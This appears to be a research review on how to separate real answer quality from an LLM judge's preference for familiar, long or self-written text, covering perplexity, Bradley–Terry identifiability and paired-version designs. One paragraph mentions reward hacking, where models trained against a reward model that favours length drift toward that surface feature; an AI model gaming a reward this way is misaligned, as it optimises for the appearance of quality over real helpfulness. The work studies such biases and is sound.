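# Separating genuine quality from evaluator familiarity when no ground truth exists

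## What quality, familiarity and missing ground truth mean

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score an answer or pick the better of two. Developers use them to compare models and help train new ones, because human graders are slower and cost more. A judge may give a text a high score because the text is good, or because it resembles what the judge would have written. Without a trusted measure of quality, the scores fit both explanations. Researchers have tried various experimental and statistical designs to separate them.

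Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) give an example in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. A user typed "Please list the blue items". GPT-3.5-Turbo replied "Sure" and listed ten. GPT-4 first explained that, as a language model, it could not see the objects around the user, then listed ten common ones and asked for more context. Five items appear on both lists. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5-Turbo's direct answer, but GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred its own.

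Perhaps GPT-4 picked the better answer. "The blue items" sounds like a reference to particular objects, so the disclaimer is apt and the closing question could help. Or GPT-4 may have picked that answer simply because its wording was familiar. The human vote doesn't settle the matter, because it comes from one person and Wataoka and colleagues regard both answers as high quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo, asked to judge the same pair, also chose its own answer. That choice agrees with the human vote, but a preference for familiar text would also produce it.

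### Judges, reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

A judge receives instructions and a text to evaluate. Its output is usually a score (often from 1 to 10), a yes or no, a choice between two texts, or a selection from several options (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*). A reward model does a similar job without a prompt asking for a verdict. It is trained to give an answer a single number, which developers use to train other models or select among their outputs. The term "evaluator" covers both judges and reward models.

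Reward models usually learn from human comparisons, as Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*. The link between comparisons and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a strength s and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

The log-odds that A wins equal s_A − s_B. A gap of 0 means even chances, a gap of 1 means that A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every strength doesn't change them.

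Leaderboards use the same formula with one strength per system. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare answers from nine systems in 4,000 human-voted contests and fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to each judge's verdicts. Kendall's τ between each judge's ranking and the human one ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and about 0 means they are unrelated. Anything that influences a judge's verdicts also influences s, so reading s as quality assumes that only quality influences the verdicts.

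The consequences go beyond incorrect leaderboard rankings. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, list model alignment and quality control among the uses of judges. When a reward model relies on a surface feature such as length, training a new model with it pushes that model towards the same feature, a failure that *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) discusses as reward hacking.

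### Familiarity and perplexity

Familiarity means how closely a text matches what an evaluator has learned to expect. The usual measure is perplexity. A language model reads a text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a text of n tokens y₁ … yₙ that follows a prompt x,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ).

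If each word in "The sky looks blue" is one token, a model might give the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.8. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.693, −2.303, −1.386 and −0.223, which average −1.151. The perplexity is therefore exp(1.151), or 3.16, which means the model was on average about as uncertain as if it had faced three equally likely tokens each time. Replacing "blue" with "bruised", which has a probability of 0.008, raises the perplexity to 10. The new sentence is worse in a weather report but may well be better in a short story.

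The formula should include the prompt x. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) at first scored stories without it. A story consisting of the word "Silence" scored 6.2 nats (natural-log units) per token, a perplexity of nearly 500, largely because the model had no earlier text indicating what the story was about.

Perplexity also depends on both the text and the model. The same paragraph can be predictable to one judge and surprising to another, so an experimenter can change familiarity by rewriting the text or by changing the evaluator. Outsiders often cannot measure perplexity because they lack access to the model's token probabilities. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain GPT-4's, so nobody knows how familiar either list of blue items was to that judge. Most of the models whose probabilities they could read favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than human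 voters did. However, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) later found some self-preference (favour for a judge's own outputs beyond what their quality warrants) even among the most predictable texts.

### Three ways to lack a ground truth

In mathematics and programming, a test can often check quality by comparing the final number with a known answer or by running the code. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) relies on this. It takes questions that the judge answers wrongly and measures how much more the judge favours its own wrong answer than a wrong answer from another model of similar ability. Superior correctness cannot explain the excess, but clarity still could, since a test for correctness doesn't grade exposition.

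For many other tasks, quality is real but nobody has measured it. For example, a lawyer could determine whether a summary of a long contract leaves out an obligation, but it would take a day's work. Medical advice is often like this too. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, addresses the possibility that a judge may rank its own answer first because that answer is best. It keeps the answer the same and compares the rank given by the judge that wrote it with the ranks given by outside judges, which requires no quality label.

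On some tasks, competent people disagree about what "good" means. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-examined the individual ratings behind three software-engineering benchmarks. Six volunteers had rated 400 commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to a change in code) from 0 to 4. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages for how well they described the change, and to 21% for how well they explained the reason for it. On nearly half, the ratings spanned two points or more. He, Shan and colleagues use the term "ground-truth illusion" for treating the median of such ratings as the uniquely correct one.

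Disagreement alone doesn't show which of these conditions an auditor is in, because raters also disagree when they are tired or misread something. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate careless errors from real differences of interpretation, and both from the distortion that arises when raters must pick one option but find two reasonable. In their study of toxicity ratings, the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several acceptable ratings.

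The condition decides which designs an auditor can use, and what each of them has to assume.

| Design | A test can check quality | Quality is real but unmeasured | Competent people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare answers of equal quality | Works, for correctness | Needs anchor labels (a small set of trusted judgments) | Works only relative to one group's ratings |
| Rewrite an answer and compare the scores | A test can confirm that the rewrite is still correct | Assumes that the rewrite left quality alone | Readers may dispute whether it did |
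| Keep the text and vary the evaluator | Works, and a test can show which evaluator errs | Shows a difference between evaluators, but not which one errs | The difference may be one of taste |
| Use an instrument, a variable that shifts familiarity and reaches the score by no other route | A test can reveal some other routes | Assumes that the instrument does not shift quality | Needs that assumption for each standard of quality |
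| Infer quality as a hidden factor behind many judges' scores | A test can check the inferred factor | Assumes a way to tell quality from other things judges share | A single quality factor may not exist |

### The causal graph

A causal graph makes these assumptions explicit. Each arrow stands for a direct influence.

```
topic ────────┐
authorship ───┼──► familiarity ───► score
quality ──────┘                       ▲
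   └──────────────────────────────────┘
```

In the simplest case, quality affects the score, as intended, and familiarity may affect it too. Familiarity depends on who wrote the text (a model's own writing is predictable to it), on the topic (a model's training data contains more about football than about falconry) and on quality, since garbled text is usually harder to predict. In most real data, authorship also affects quality, because some models write better answers than others.

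In a study of how familiarity affects scores, quality is a confounder, meaning that it affects both familiarity and the score and so can mimic a causal effect of familiarity. A better text may also score higher partly because it is easier to predict, which makes familiarity a mediator of quality's effect, a variable on the path from the cause to the effect.

How badly confounding can mislead is easy to calculate. Suppose that score = βQ + αF + noise, where Q is quality, F is familiarity (higher for more predictable text) and the noise is unrelated to either. An analyst who compares scores with familiarity and ignores quality will estimate a slope of

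α + β · Cov(Q, F) / Var(F).

When α = 0, the judge has no preference for familiar text. But if β = 1, Q and F have equal variance, and their correlation is 0.4, the analyst still finds a slope of 0.4 and reports a bias.

The quantity of interest is easiest to define with potential outcomes. Let S(q, f) be the score an evaluator would give a text if its quality were q and its familiarity were f. Each text has one such score for every combination of q and f, but we observe only the score at its actual quality and familiarity. Estimating the others requires assumptions, along with data from other texts or from experiments.

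A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, would fix its value. *BayesJudge* (2026) gives a clear example using position bias, a judge's tendency to favour whichever answer it sees first. Let θ be the judge's real preference for answer A over B and b its preference for the first position. With A shown first, the log-odds for A are 2(θ + b). Any θ fits if b makes up the difference, however many times the comparison is repeated in that order. With B shown first, the log-odds for A become 2(θ − b). If the log-odds are 2 with A first and 1 with B first, then θ is 0.75 and b is 0.25.

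Familiarity can't be swapped between two texts in this way, because changing how predictable a text is also changes other things about it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) splits the Bradley–Terry strength into a quality θ and a coefficient c on observable features such as length, but verdicts alone do not determine both θ and c.

### Holding quality fixed, or changing the text

The effect of familiarity at fixed quality is S(q, f′) − S(q, f). In the linear model, this effect is α per unit of familiarity. Editing a text usually changes both quality and familiarity, so the score changes by S(q′, f′) − S(q, f), the total effect of the edit. If β = 1 and α = 0.5, an edit that adds one unit of quality and two of familiarity raises the score by 2, and familiarity accounts for half of that rise. An auditor who attributed the whole rise to familiarity would overstate the bias by a factor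 of two.

Nik Khah and Bahreini ran into this problem when they tried to produce stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. Asking a model for an improbable story barely changed predictability. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often, increased surprise by 0.77 nats per token, roughly doubling perplexity. But when they read four of the pairs without knowing which story was which, the ordinary stories all scored 5 out of 5 for coherence, while the high-temperature stories scored 2, 3, 4 and 4. One of the high-temperature stories said that a river had not existed for centuries, then said a paragraph later that it must have "gotten erased" from the map. A judge that marked such stories down would have been right, but its scores would have looked like a bias against unpredictable text.

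In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) try to measure the fixed-quality effect directly. They model the reward as true utility plus α times the text's log-likelihood under a base model, one not yet trained on human preferences. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and were rated equally correct. The more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 under one base model and 0.65 under another.

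Because the raters here were people, the human labels that auditors would like to use as ground truth may already reflect a preference for familiar text. How much of that preference is bias depends on whether quality consists only of correctness. If two answers are equally correct but one is better organised, a rater can rightly find that one more helpful. If well-organised answers are also more predictable, α will include the effect of better organisation.

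### Whether fluency is part of quality

Psychologists have had a version of this argument about people, who are more inclined to believe statements that they find easy to process. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) defends this tendency. Repetition makes statements easier to process, and if it does so equally for true and false ones, an easily processed statement is probably true whenever most of the statements a person has met are true. If 90% are true and people accept 60% of the familiar ones, they will be right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time, which is better than guessing. Reber and Unkelbach point out that most experiments deliberately break the link between familiarity and truth, which makes relying on ease of processing look like an error.

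The same caution applies to audits of language models. An experiment that holds quality fixed removes the correlation between quality and predictability that makes predictability useful. An evaluator that measures quality imperfectly and uses predictability to improve its estimate will show a positive α in that experiment, but may still make fewer mistakes in ordinary use than one that ignores predictability.

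How useful the cue is depends on the texts, because clear prose and dull prose are both often predictable. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) found that human ratings generally rise with a text's likelihood under a model up to a point, then fall; the most likely sentences were surprisingly poor. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose that this happens because good text carries about as much information as natural language typically does, and readers dislike text that carries much more or much less.

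Using familiarity as a cue to quality does the most harm when something other than quality makes an answer familiar, most obviously when the judge wrote it. A judge's own answers are predictable to it whether they are good or bad, so a judge that relies on predictability will favour them when comparing them with other answers.

That still leaves open what Q includes. *CARE* (2026), which infers hidden factors from the scores of several judges, compares its non-quality factors with length, formatting and readability, and describes such features as cues that may sway judges but aren't part of a paper's quality. That is reasonable for a scientific result, but readability is a large part of what makes a patient leaflet good. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) concludes that anyone choosing a judge has to consider which biases are acceptable for their purpose.

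Auditors must decide what counts as quality before they can report a number for bias. Suppose that putting an answer into plainer words raises a judge's score by 0.4 and changes nothing else. An auditor who counts plainness as quality will find no bias, while one who counts only correctness will find a bias of 0.4. More data would make each auditor more certain of their figure but wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because they already agree on the measurements.

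## Why pairwise verdicts alone cannot separate the two, and how paired versions can

Suppose the auditors agree that length is not part of quality but suspect that their judge favours long answers. The usual remedy is to add a term for length to the Bradley–Terry model, fit the model to the judge's verdicts, and set that term to zero. In principle, an answer's remaining strength is its quality.

### Adding a term for length

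Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied this remedy to a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Length had a large influence on the results. When they asked the baseline model for as much detail as possible, it beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time. When they asked it to be concise, it won 22.9%. They wrote the log-odds that model m beats baseline b as

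(θ_m − θ_b) + w · tanh(Δlength / sd) + a term for the instruction's difficulty,

where sd is the standard deviation of the length difference and tanh is a function that levels off, so that a huge difference counts for little more than a large one. Setting Δlength to 0 gives an estimate of how often m would win if both models wrote equally long answers. By that estimate, the same two requests moved the baseline's win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%.

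The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on users' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favours length more than the voters do, but the voters may favour it too. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied the same correction to the Arena's own votes, with terms for length, headers, bold text and lists. GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had a much larger effect than formatting. Arena still uses this method and added terms for two newly noticed biases in May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

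Both leaderboards give each model a single strength, while the length of its answers varies from one question to the next. The regression can therefore compare a model's long answers with its short ones, and the verdicts determine a coefficient for length. But calling that coefficient a bias assumes that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones. Li and colleagues mention a likely exception, an answer that is longer and better because it works through its reasoning.

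Dubois and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tried to cheat their own benchmark. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and estimated a win rate of 25.9%, although the actual win rate was 3.7%. Adding a penalty on large length coefficients lowered the estimate to 12.2%. Both fits used the same verdicts, so the difference came entirely from the penalty.

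### Why the verdicts cannot determine the coefficient

An auditor who wants to find the best answers, rather than the best model, must estimate a separate strength for each answer. Each strength is then paired with only one length. Xu and colleagues prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that in this case the verdicts carry no information about the length coefficient.

Their model gives answer i a quality θ_i and an observed feature x_i, for example 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. The log-odds that the judge prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b are

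θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ,

where c is the judge's preference for the feature and κ its preference for the first position. Now choose any number δ, and replace every θ_i with θ′_i = θ_i + δx_i and c with c′ = c − δ. The log-odds become

(θ_a + δx_a) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(x_a − x_b) + κ = θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ.

The terms in δ cancel, so every verdict has the same probability as before, no matter which pairs the judge compares or how often. The verdicts determine only κ and, up to a constant added for every answer, the apparent quality φ_i = θ_i + cx_i.

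Suppose a judge compares three answers, of which A and B are elaborate and C is terse, so x = (1, 1, 0). One auditor believes that their qualities are θ = (1, 0, 0) and that the judge's preference for elaboration is c = 0.5. The apparent qualities are then (1.5, 0.5, 0). Ignoring position, A beats B 73% of the time, A beats C 82% of the time, and B beats C 62% of the time. Another auditor believes that the judge has no bias, so c = 0 and θ = (1.5, 0.5, 0). The apparent qualities and all three win probabilities are the same under both beliefs, even though the first auditor thinks B and C are equally good and the second thinks B is better. Other values of c, with θ adjusted to match, fit just as well.

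| Assumed c | θ for A, B, C | Order by quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | A, B, C |
| 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | A, then B and C level |
| 1 | 0.5, −0.5, 0 | A, C, B |
| 2 | −0.5, −1.5, 0 | C, A, B |

If c is 2, the terse answer is the best of the three. Only the gap between A and B, which are both elaborate, is the same in every row.

Swapping the order of two answers, which lets *BayesJudge* isolate position bias, is no help here, because length is part of the text.

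Xu and colleagues say their proof would not surprise a psychometrician. They complain that people who correct LLM judges report the coefficient as though they had measured it.

### What the prior decides

Software will nevertheless print a value for c. It can do so because analysts give the unknowns prior distributions, in this case normal distributions centred on zero, with variance 1/λ for each θ_i and τ² for c. Many combinations of θ and c fit the verdicts equally well, and the software returns the one that is most probable under the prior. With enough comparisons to pin down φ for all N answers, the fitted coefficient is

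ĉ = λN · Cov(φ, x) / (λN · Var(x) + 1/τ²).

When 1/τ² is small, this is the slope of apparent quality on the feature. For a yes-or-no feature, that slope is the average apparent quality of the elaborate answers minus that of the terse ones. The model treats this whole difference as bias, which is right if elaborate and terse answers are equally good on average.

In the example, the elaborate answers average 1 and the terse one has 0. With λ = 1 and 1/τ² = 0.1, the values that Xu and colleagues use, ĉ is 0.87 and the estimated qualities are (0.63, −0.37, 0), which puts C above B. With 1/τ² = 1 instead, ĉ is 0.40 and the estimates are (1.10, 0.10, 0), which puts B above C. The two analysts rank B and C differently from the same verdicts because they chose different values of τ.

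The choice of τ matters less in larger sets. With 30 answers, half of them elaborate, raising τ from 0.1 to 1 reduces ĉ by only about a tenth. But the assumption that elaborate answers are no better than terse ones matters just as much. Estimating τ from the verdicts doesn't help, since every τ still selects one of the combinations that fit the verdicts equally well.

Statisticians who rank things other than chatbots also have to choose an assumption. Fan, Hou and Yu (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*, require the part of each item's strength that its features don't explain to be uncorrelated with those features. For the three answers, this gives c = 1 and puts C above B. Fan, Hou and Yu (2024), in *Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores*, assume instead that the features fully explain most items and that only a few have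 any strength of their own. Under this assumption, either A is exceptionally good and c = 0.5, or B is exceptionally bad and c = 1.5. The 2024 paper's guarantee of a unique solution would need at least four answers here. The papers' applications include Pokémon battles and choosing stocks, where total strength is enough to predict a winner, but an auditor needs to know how much of that strength comes from the features and how much is the item's own.

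### More comparisons do not help

Xu and colleagues checked the proof on real verdicts using a profile likelihood. For each of several values of c, up to 1 above and below their estimate, they found the θ and κ that best fitted the verdicts and recorded the log-likelihood. If the verdicts supported a particular c, the log-likelihood would fall on either side of it. A fall of 1 nat means the verdicts are 2.7 times less probable.

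Four open-weight judges gave verdicts on 48 pools of answers. The largest pools had 80 answers and 6,320 comparisons, about 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. In all 48 pools, the log-likelihood changed by 0.0000 nats.

An auditor who repeats this check must refit θ at every value of c. In an earlier version, Xu and colleagues changed c but held θ fixed. The log-likelihood fell sharply, which looked like evidence about c, but it fell only because θ had not been adjusted to compensate.

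### Two versions of one answer

Xu and colleagues propose solving this by showing the judge the same content in two versions. Each answer consists of six statements about the Moon, drawn from a bank of 12 true and 12 false ones, and its quality is the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. The terse version lists the statements. The elaborate version adds an authoritative-sounding clause with no content to each statement, so the two versions share one θ.

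When the judge compares them, θ cancels. The log-odds for the elaborate version are c + κ if it comes first and c − κ if it comes second, and the average of the two is c.

In the example with three answers, suppose the auditors write a terse version of A. A judge with c = 0.5 will prefer the elaborate version 62% of the time, while a judge with c = 0 will choose it half the time. The two accounts implied the same probability for every earlier comparison but differ on this one.

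With paired versions, the log-likelihood falls as c moves away from its best value. The fall was 10.8 nats with 8 contents, 30.8 with 15, 75.3 with 25 and 172.7 with 40. This gives c a maximum-likelihood estimate, which it did not have without paired versions. A strong prior on quality can still pull the fitted c away from that estimate (by 0.66 on average at λ = 5, against 0.09 at λ = 0.2), but an analyst can avoid this by using a weaker prior.

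The 172.7 nats and the 0.0000 nats come from the same verdicts. Xu and colleagues gave each version its own θ in the unpaired analysis and made the two versions share one θ in the paired analysis. The information about c therefore depends on the assumption that the two versions are equal in quality.

If elaboration changes real quality by an amount d, comparing the two versions measures c + d. Suppose the elaborate version wins 73% of the time, which makes c + d equal to 1. The judge may be biased and the versions equally good (c = 1, d = 0), or the judge may be unbiased and the elaborate version better (c = 0, d = 1). Comparing versions of more contents would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but it would not separate c from d.

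An auditor can use the verdicts for a partial check by fitting each version separately and seeing whether the gap between the two is the same for every piece of content. If the gap varies, then either the effect on quality or the judge's bias varies. But the check will miss an effect on quality that is the same for every piece of content.

### Whether the two versions are equally good

In the Moon answers, both versions contain the same true and false statements, so they are equally accurate. They may not be equally good, because a reader might reasonably mark down the elaborate version for wasting words. In that case d is negative, and the paired estimate understates the judge's bias.

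The effect of elaboration also depends on the kind of text added. In separate tests on answers with equal content, GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborate version every time, but it marked answers down when the extra text was obvious filler. A coefficient measured with one kind of added text may not apply to another.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* directly tests the assumption that the two versions are equally good. For each of five features, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, so people mostly favoured the list too. An auditor who assumed equal quality would count all of the models' preference for lists as bias. For flattery, people chose the flattering version about half the time, while LLM judges chose it in roughly 75–85% of cases. The assumption therefore looks reasonable on average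 for flattery, and most of the judges' preference looks like bias.

One example in the same work shows how easily a longer version can pick up content. The base answer states that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer one specifies aerobic exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions a fall in cortisol. These details add information, so a judge might be right to prefer it. Whenever a language model does the rewriting, it can introduce unintended changes like these.

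### Where correction helped and where it hurt

Auditors who have only one version of each answer can still use the prior-based correction and hope that its assumption holds. It held for the Moon answers because Xu and colleagues assigned elaboration almost independently of quality. They gave fifteen judges pools of 30 answers, five of which were fully correct, and measured recall, the share of those five that ended up in the top five.

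| Judge | Pools | ĉ | Recall, uncorrected | Recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 1.78 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 1.45 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | 1.32 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
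| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The correction raised recall by 0.20 to 0.32 for five cheap judges, although only Llama and Qwen had enough pools for a meaningful significance test. Subtracting the length trend from the uncorrected strengths worked equally well. The correction made results somewhat worse for Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred terse answers.

Seven of the stronger judges found all five correct answers without any correction. Their bias on this task was small, but each judged at most three pools. Strong models can also recognise a false statement about the Moon, so they have little need of other cues here. The same judges might rely more on elaboration when they can't check the content, which these pools don't test.

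Results on existing benchmarks depended on whether longer answers tended to be better. LLMBar contains 419 pairs of answers with human verdicts, and in some subsets the worse answer was deliberately made more attractive. In one of these subsets, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, while the human verdicts favoured it 13% of the time. Correcting for length and format raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the human verdicts from 58% to 86%. In the subset of natural pairs, where the longer answer was better about half the time, agreement barely changed, from 94% to 93%. However, Xu and colleagues fitted this correction using the human verdicts. The improvement shows that the judge's preference for length was misplaced, but it is little evidence of how well a correction would work without labels.

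On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to score higher, and the correction reduced recall from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, it reduced recall from 0.58 to 0.52. The Nectar result is hard to interpret because the reference ranking comes from GPT-4. If GPT-4 shares the judge's preference for length, a correction that brought the ranking closer to real quality would look harmful.

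The formula for ĉ explains the pattern. With a weak prior,

ĉ = c + b, where b = Cov(θ, x) / Var(x).

Here b is the real quality that comes with one unit of the feature. Subtracting ĉx from the apparent quality leaves θ − bx. The correction therefore replaces an elaborate answer's undeserved advantage of c with an undeserved handicap of b.

In simulations, correction helped steadily less as the correlation between quality and elaboration rose, and eventually did harm. The correlation at which it became harmful was 0.22 for a judge with a true bias of 0.5 and 0.60 for a judge with a bias of 3, since correction helps more when the judge is strongly biased. This threshold also rose from 0.22 in pools of 15 answers to 0.52 in pools of 60. None of these figures can serve as a cut-off, because an auditor without quality labels doesn't know the correlation.

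### The anchor gate

A small number of trusted labels can help an auditor decide whether to apply a correction. Xu and colleagues propose a gate that uses pairwise labels as anchors. The auditor ranks the answers with and without the correction, and uses the corrected ranking only if it agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one does.

The gate was tested on 60 pools across five judges, with 100 sets of anchors drawn for each pool. It wrongly allowed the correction in 2 of 6,000 decisions with five anchors, and never with ten or more. Because sets of anchors from the same pool are not independent, the safer count for ten or more anchors is zero errors in 60 pools, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 6%.

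The gate is much worse at allowing corrections that would help. It allowed 22% of them with five anchors and 59% with forty. With forty anchors, recall on those pools was 0.76, while correcting every time would have reached 0.85.

Forty anchors cost about $0.14, ten times the cost of judging a pool with GPT-4o-mini. If 100 similar pools share one set of anchors, judging and anchors together cost about 1.5 cents per pool. Using GPT-5.1 as the judge instead would cost 28 cents, for a recall of 0.93 rather than 0.89. The saving depends on length relating to quality in the same way in all 100 pools.

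These prices assume that a strong language model supplies the anchors. Relying on a model is a serious weakness when models share the suspected bias. If the strong model also overrates elaborate answers, its labels will match the uncorrected ranking, and the gate will block a correction that the cheap judge needs. Human anchors cost more, and they solve the problem only if people don't have the same preference.

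### When the feature is familiarity

For a single judge, familiarity is another fixed feature of each text, so the proof applies unchanged. Even if an auditor lets x be the negative log-perplexity of each answer, the judge's verdicts do not determine c. The prior's assumption also looks doubtful here. Human ratings tend to rise with predictability up to a point, so familiar answers are probably better on average over part of the range. The correction would then remove some real quality.

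Xu and colleagues suggest that x could also record whether an answer comes from the judge's own model family. The same difficulty arises, because a judge whose family writes better answers can produce the same verdicts as a judge that overrates its family.

Several judges can provide information that one judge cannot, without any text being rewritten, because the same text may be familiar to one judge and unfamiliar to another. Suppose that A is better than B by 0.4 and that two judges both have c = 0.5. A is one unit more familiar than B to the first judge and one unit less familiar to the second. Their log-odds for A are then 0.9 and −0.1. The average, 0.4, is the difference in quality, and half the gap between them, 0.5, is c.

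The assumption of equality now applies to the judges, which must both respond to the same quality, equally strongly, and have the same c. If one judge knows more about the subject of answer A, that knowledge may justify a different rating, but the calculation will attribute the difference to familiarity. The judges must also differ in which texts are familiar to them. If A is one unit more familiar to both, both give log-odds of 0.9, which a quality gap of 0.9 with no bias would also produce. This may often happen with judges trained on much the same text.

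Arena relies on similar variation among its human voters. Some of its votes come from conversations that begin with one model and then become a contest between two others. A contestant had an advantage if its developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier turns. Because the same contestant sometimes had this advantage and sometimes didn't, Arena can estimate a coefficient for it from the votes, which Arena treats as bias. But part of the coefficient could reflect real quality, because a model may be better at continuing a conversation started by another model from the same developer. In that case, the coefficient is again c + d.

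Paired versions would work for familiarity if someone could write two texts that were equally good but differed in predictability. This is harder than adding empty clauses. The stories generated at high temperature, for example, lost their coherence. The difference in familiarity also has to be measured separately for each judge. For judges that don't reveal their token probabilities, a pair of versions gives only the product c(x₁ − x₂), the effect of that rewrite on that judge. If a rewrite raised the log-odds by 0.3, an auditor would not know whether the judge had a weak preference for familiarity and the rewrite changed familiarity a lot, or the judge had a strong preference and the rewrite changed it only a little.

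## Controlling for perplexity

When a judge's token probabilities are available, an auditor can measure how predictable each answer is to that judge and compare equally predictable answers. If the judge favours its own answers overall but not in this comparison, familiarity seems to explain the preference.

### Where the familiarity explanation came from

Wataoka and colleagues used data from Chatbot Arena, 33,000 conversations in which a user had voted between two models' answers. They had eight of the models judge pairs in both orders, and first measured self-preference by treating the votes as ground truth. Their bias score is

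P(judge picks its own answer | voter picked it) − P(judge picks the other answer | voter picked that one).

GPT-4 agreed with voters in 94.5% of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of the 278 pairs where they preferred the other model's. The difference gives it a bias score of 0.52, the highest of the eight judges. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B came next, and three judges scored slightly below zero.

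Noise in the votes can produce a bias score like GPT-4's. Suppose that GPT-4's answer is better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, that GPT-4 always picks the better answer, and that voters get a random 10% of pairs wrong. GPT-4's answers receive 820 votes, and GPT-4 agrees with 810 of them, or 99%. The other answers receive 180 votes, but half of these are mistakes, so GPT-4 agrees with only 50%. The difference between the two rates gives GPT-4 a bias score of 0.49, even though it judged every pair correctly.

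Wataoka and colleagues looked for a cause by grouping the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. In each group, they compared how often the judge and the voters chose the first answer. They lacked token probabilities for GPT-4, the judge with the highest bias score, and for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Four of the other six judges responded to perplexity more strongly than the voters did, as did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models they added later.

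They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose the first answer about equally often in both sets. Every judge also assigned lower perplexity, on average, to its own answers than to other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that judges favour text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it, and that this is why they favour their own. The model oasst-pythia-12b fits this account poorly. Its choices depended more on perplexity than voters' choices did, and its own answers were predictable to it, yet its bias score was slightly negative.

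Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, had already found a similar pattern in scores for single texts. They correlated each text's log-probability with the amount by which a model's score exceeded the human score, using Llama's probabilities in place of GPT-3.5's. The correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama-2-13B on sentences generated from data, and 0.43 and 0.21 on corrections of grammatical errors. On the data task, the correlations were lower for fluency (0.26 and 0.20) than for relevance (0.43 and 0.28), perhaps because predictability is real evidence of fluency. A text's total log-probability falls with every added token, so a model that marks long texts down too harshly would also produce a positive correlation.

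A stronger version of the test uses answers whose correctness is known. In *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025), Tian, Lu and colleagues had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters solve the same mathematics problems. They kept 630 sets in which all three models reached the same final answer, which was correct in half the sets and wrong in the other half. Each model then judged all 1,890 solutions. The researchers measured each judge's leniency as the share of wrong solutions it accepted minus the share of correct solutions it rejected. Qwen2-7B's leniency was 66 points towards its own solutions and 3 towards Mistral's. When the researchers sorted the solutions into ten groups by perplexity, leniency fell as perplexity rose for all three judges.

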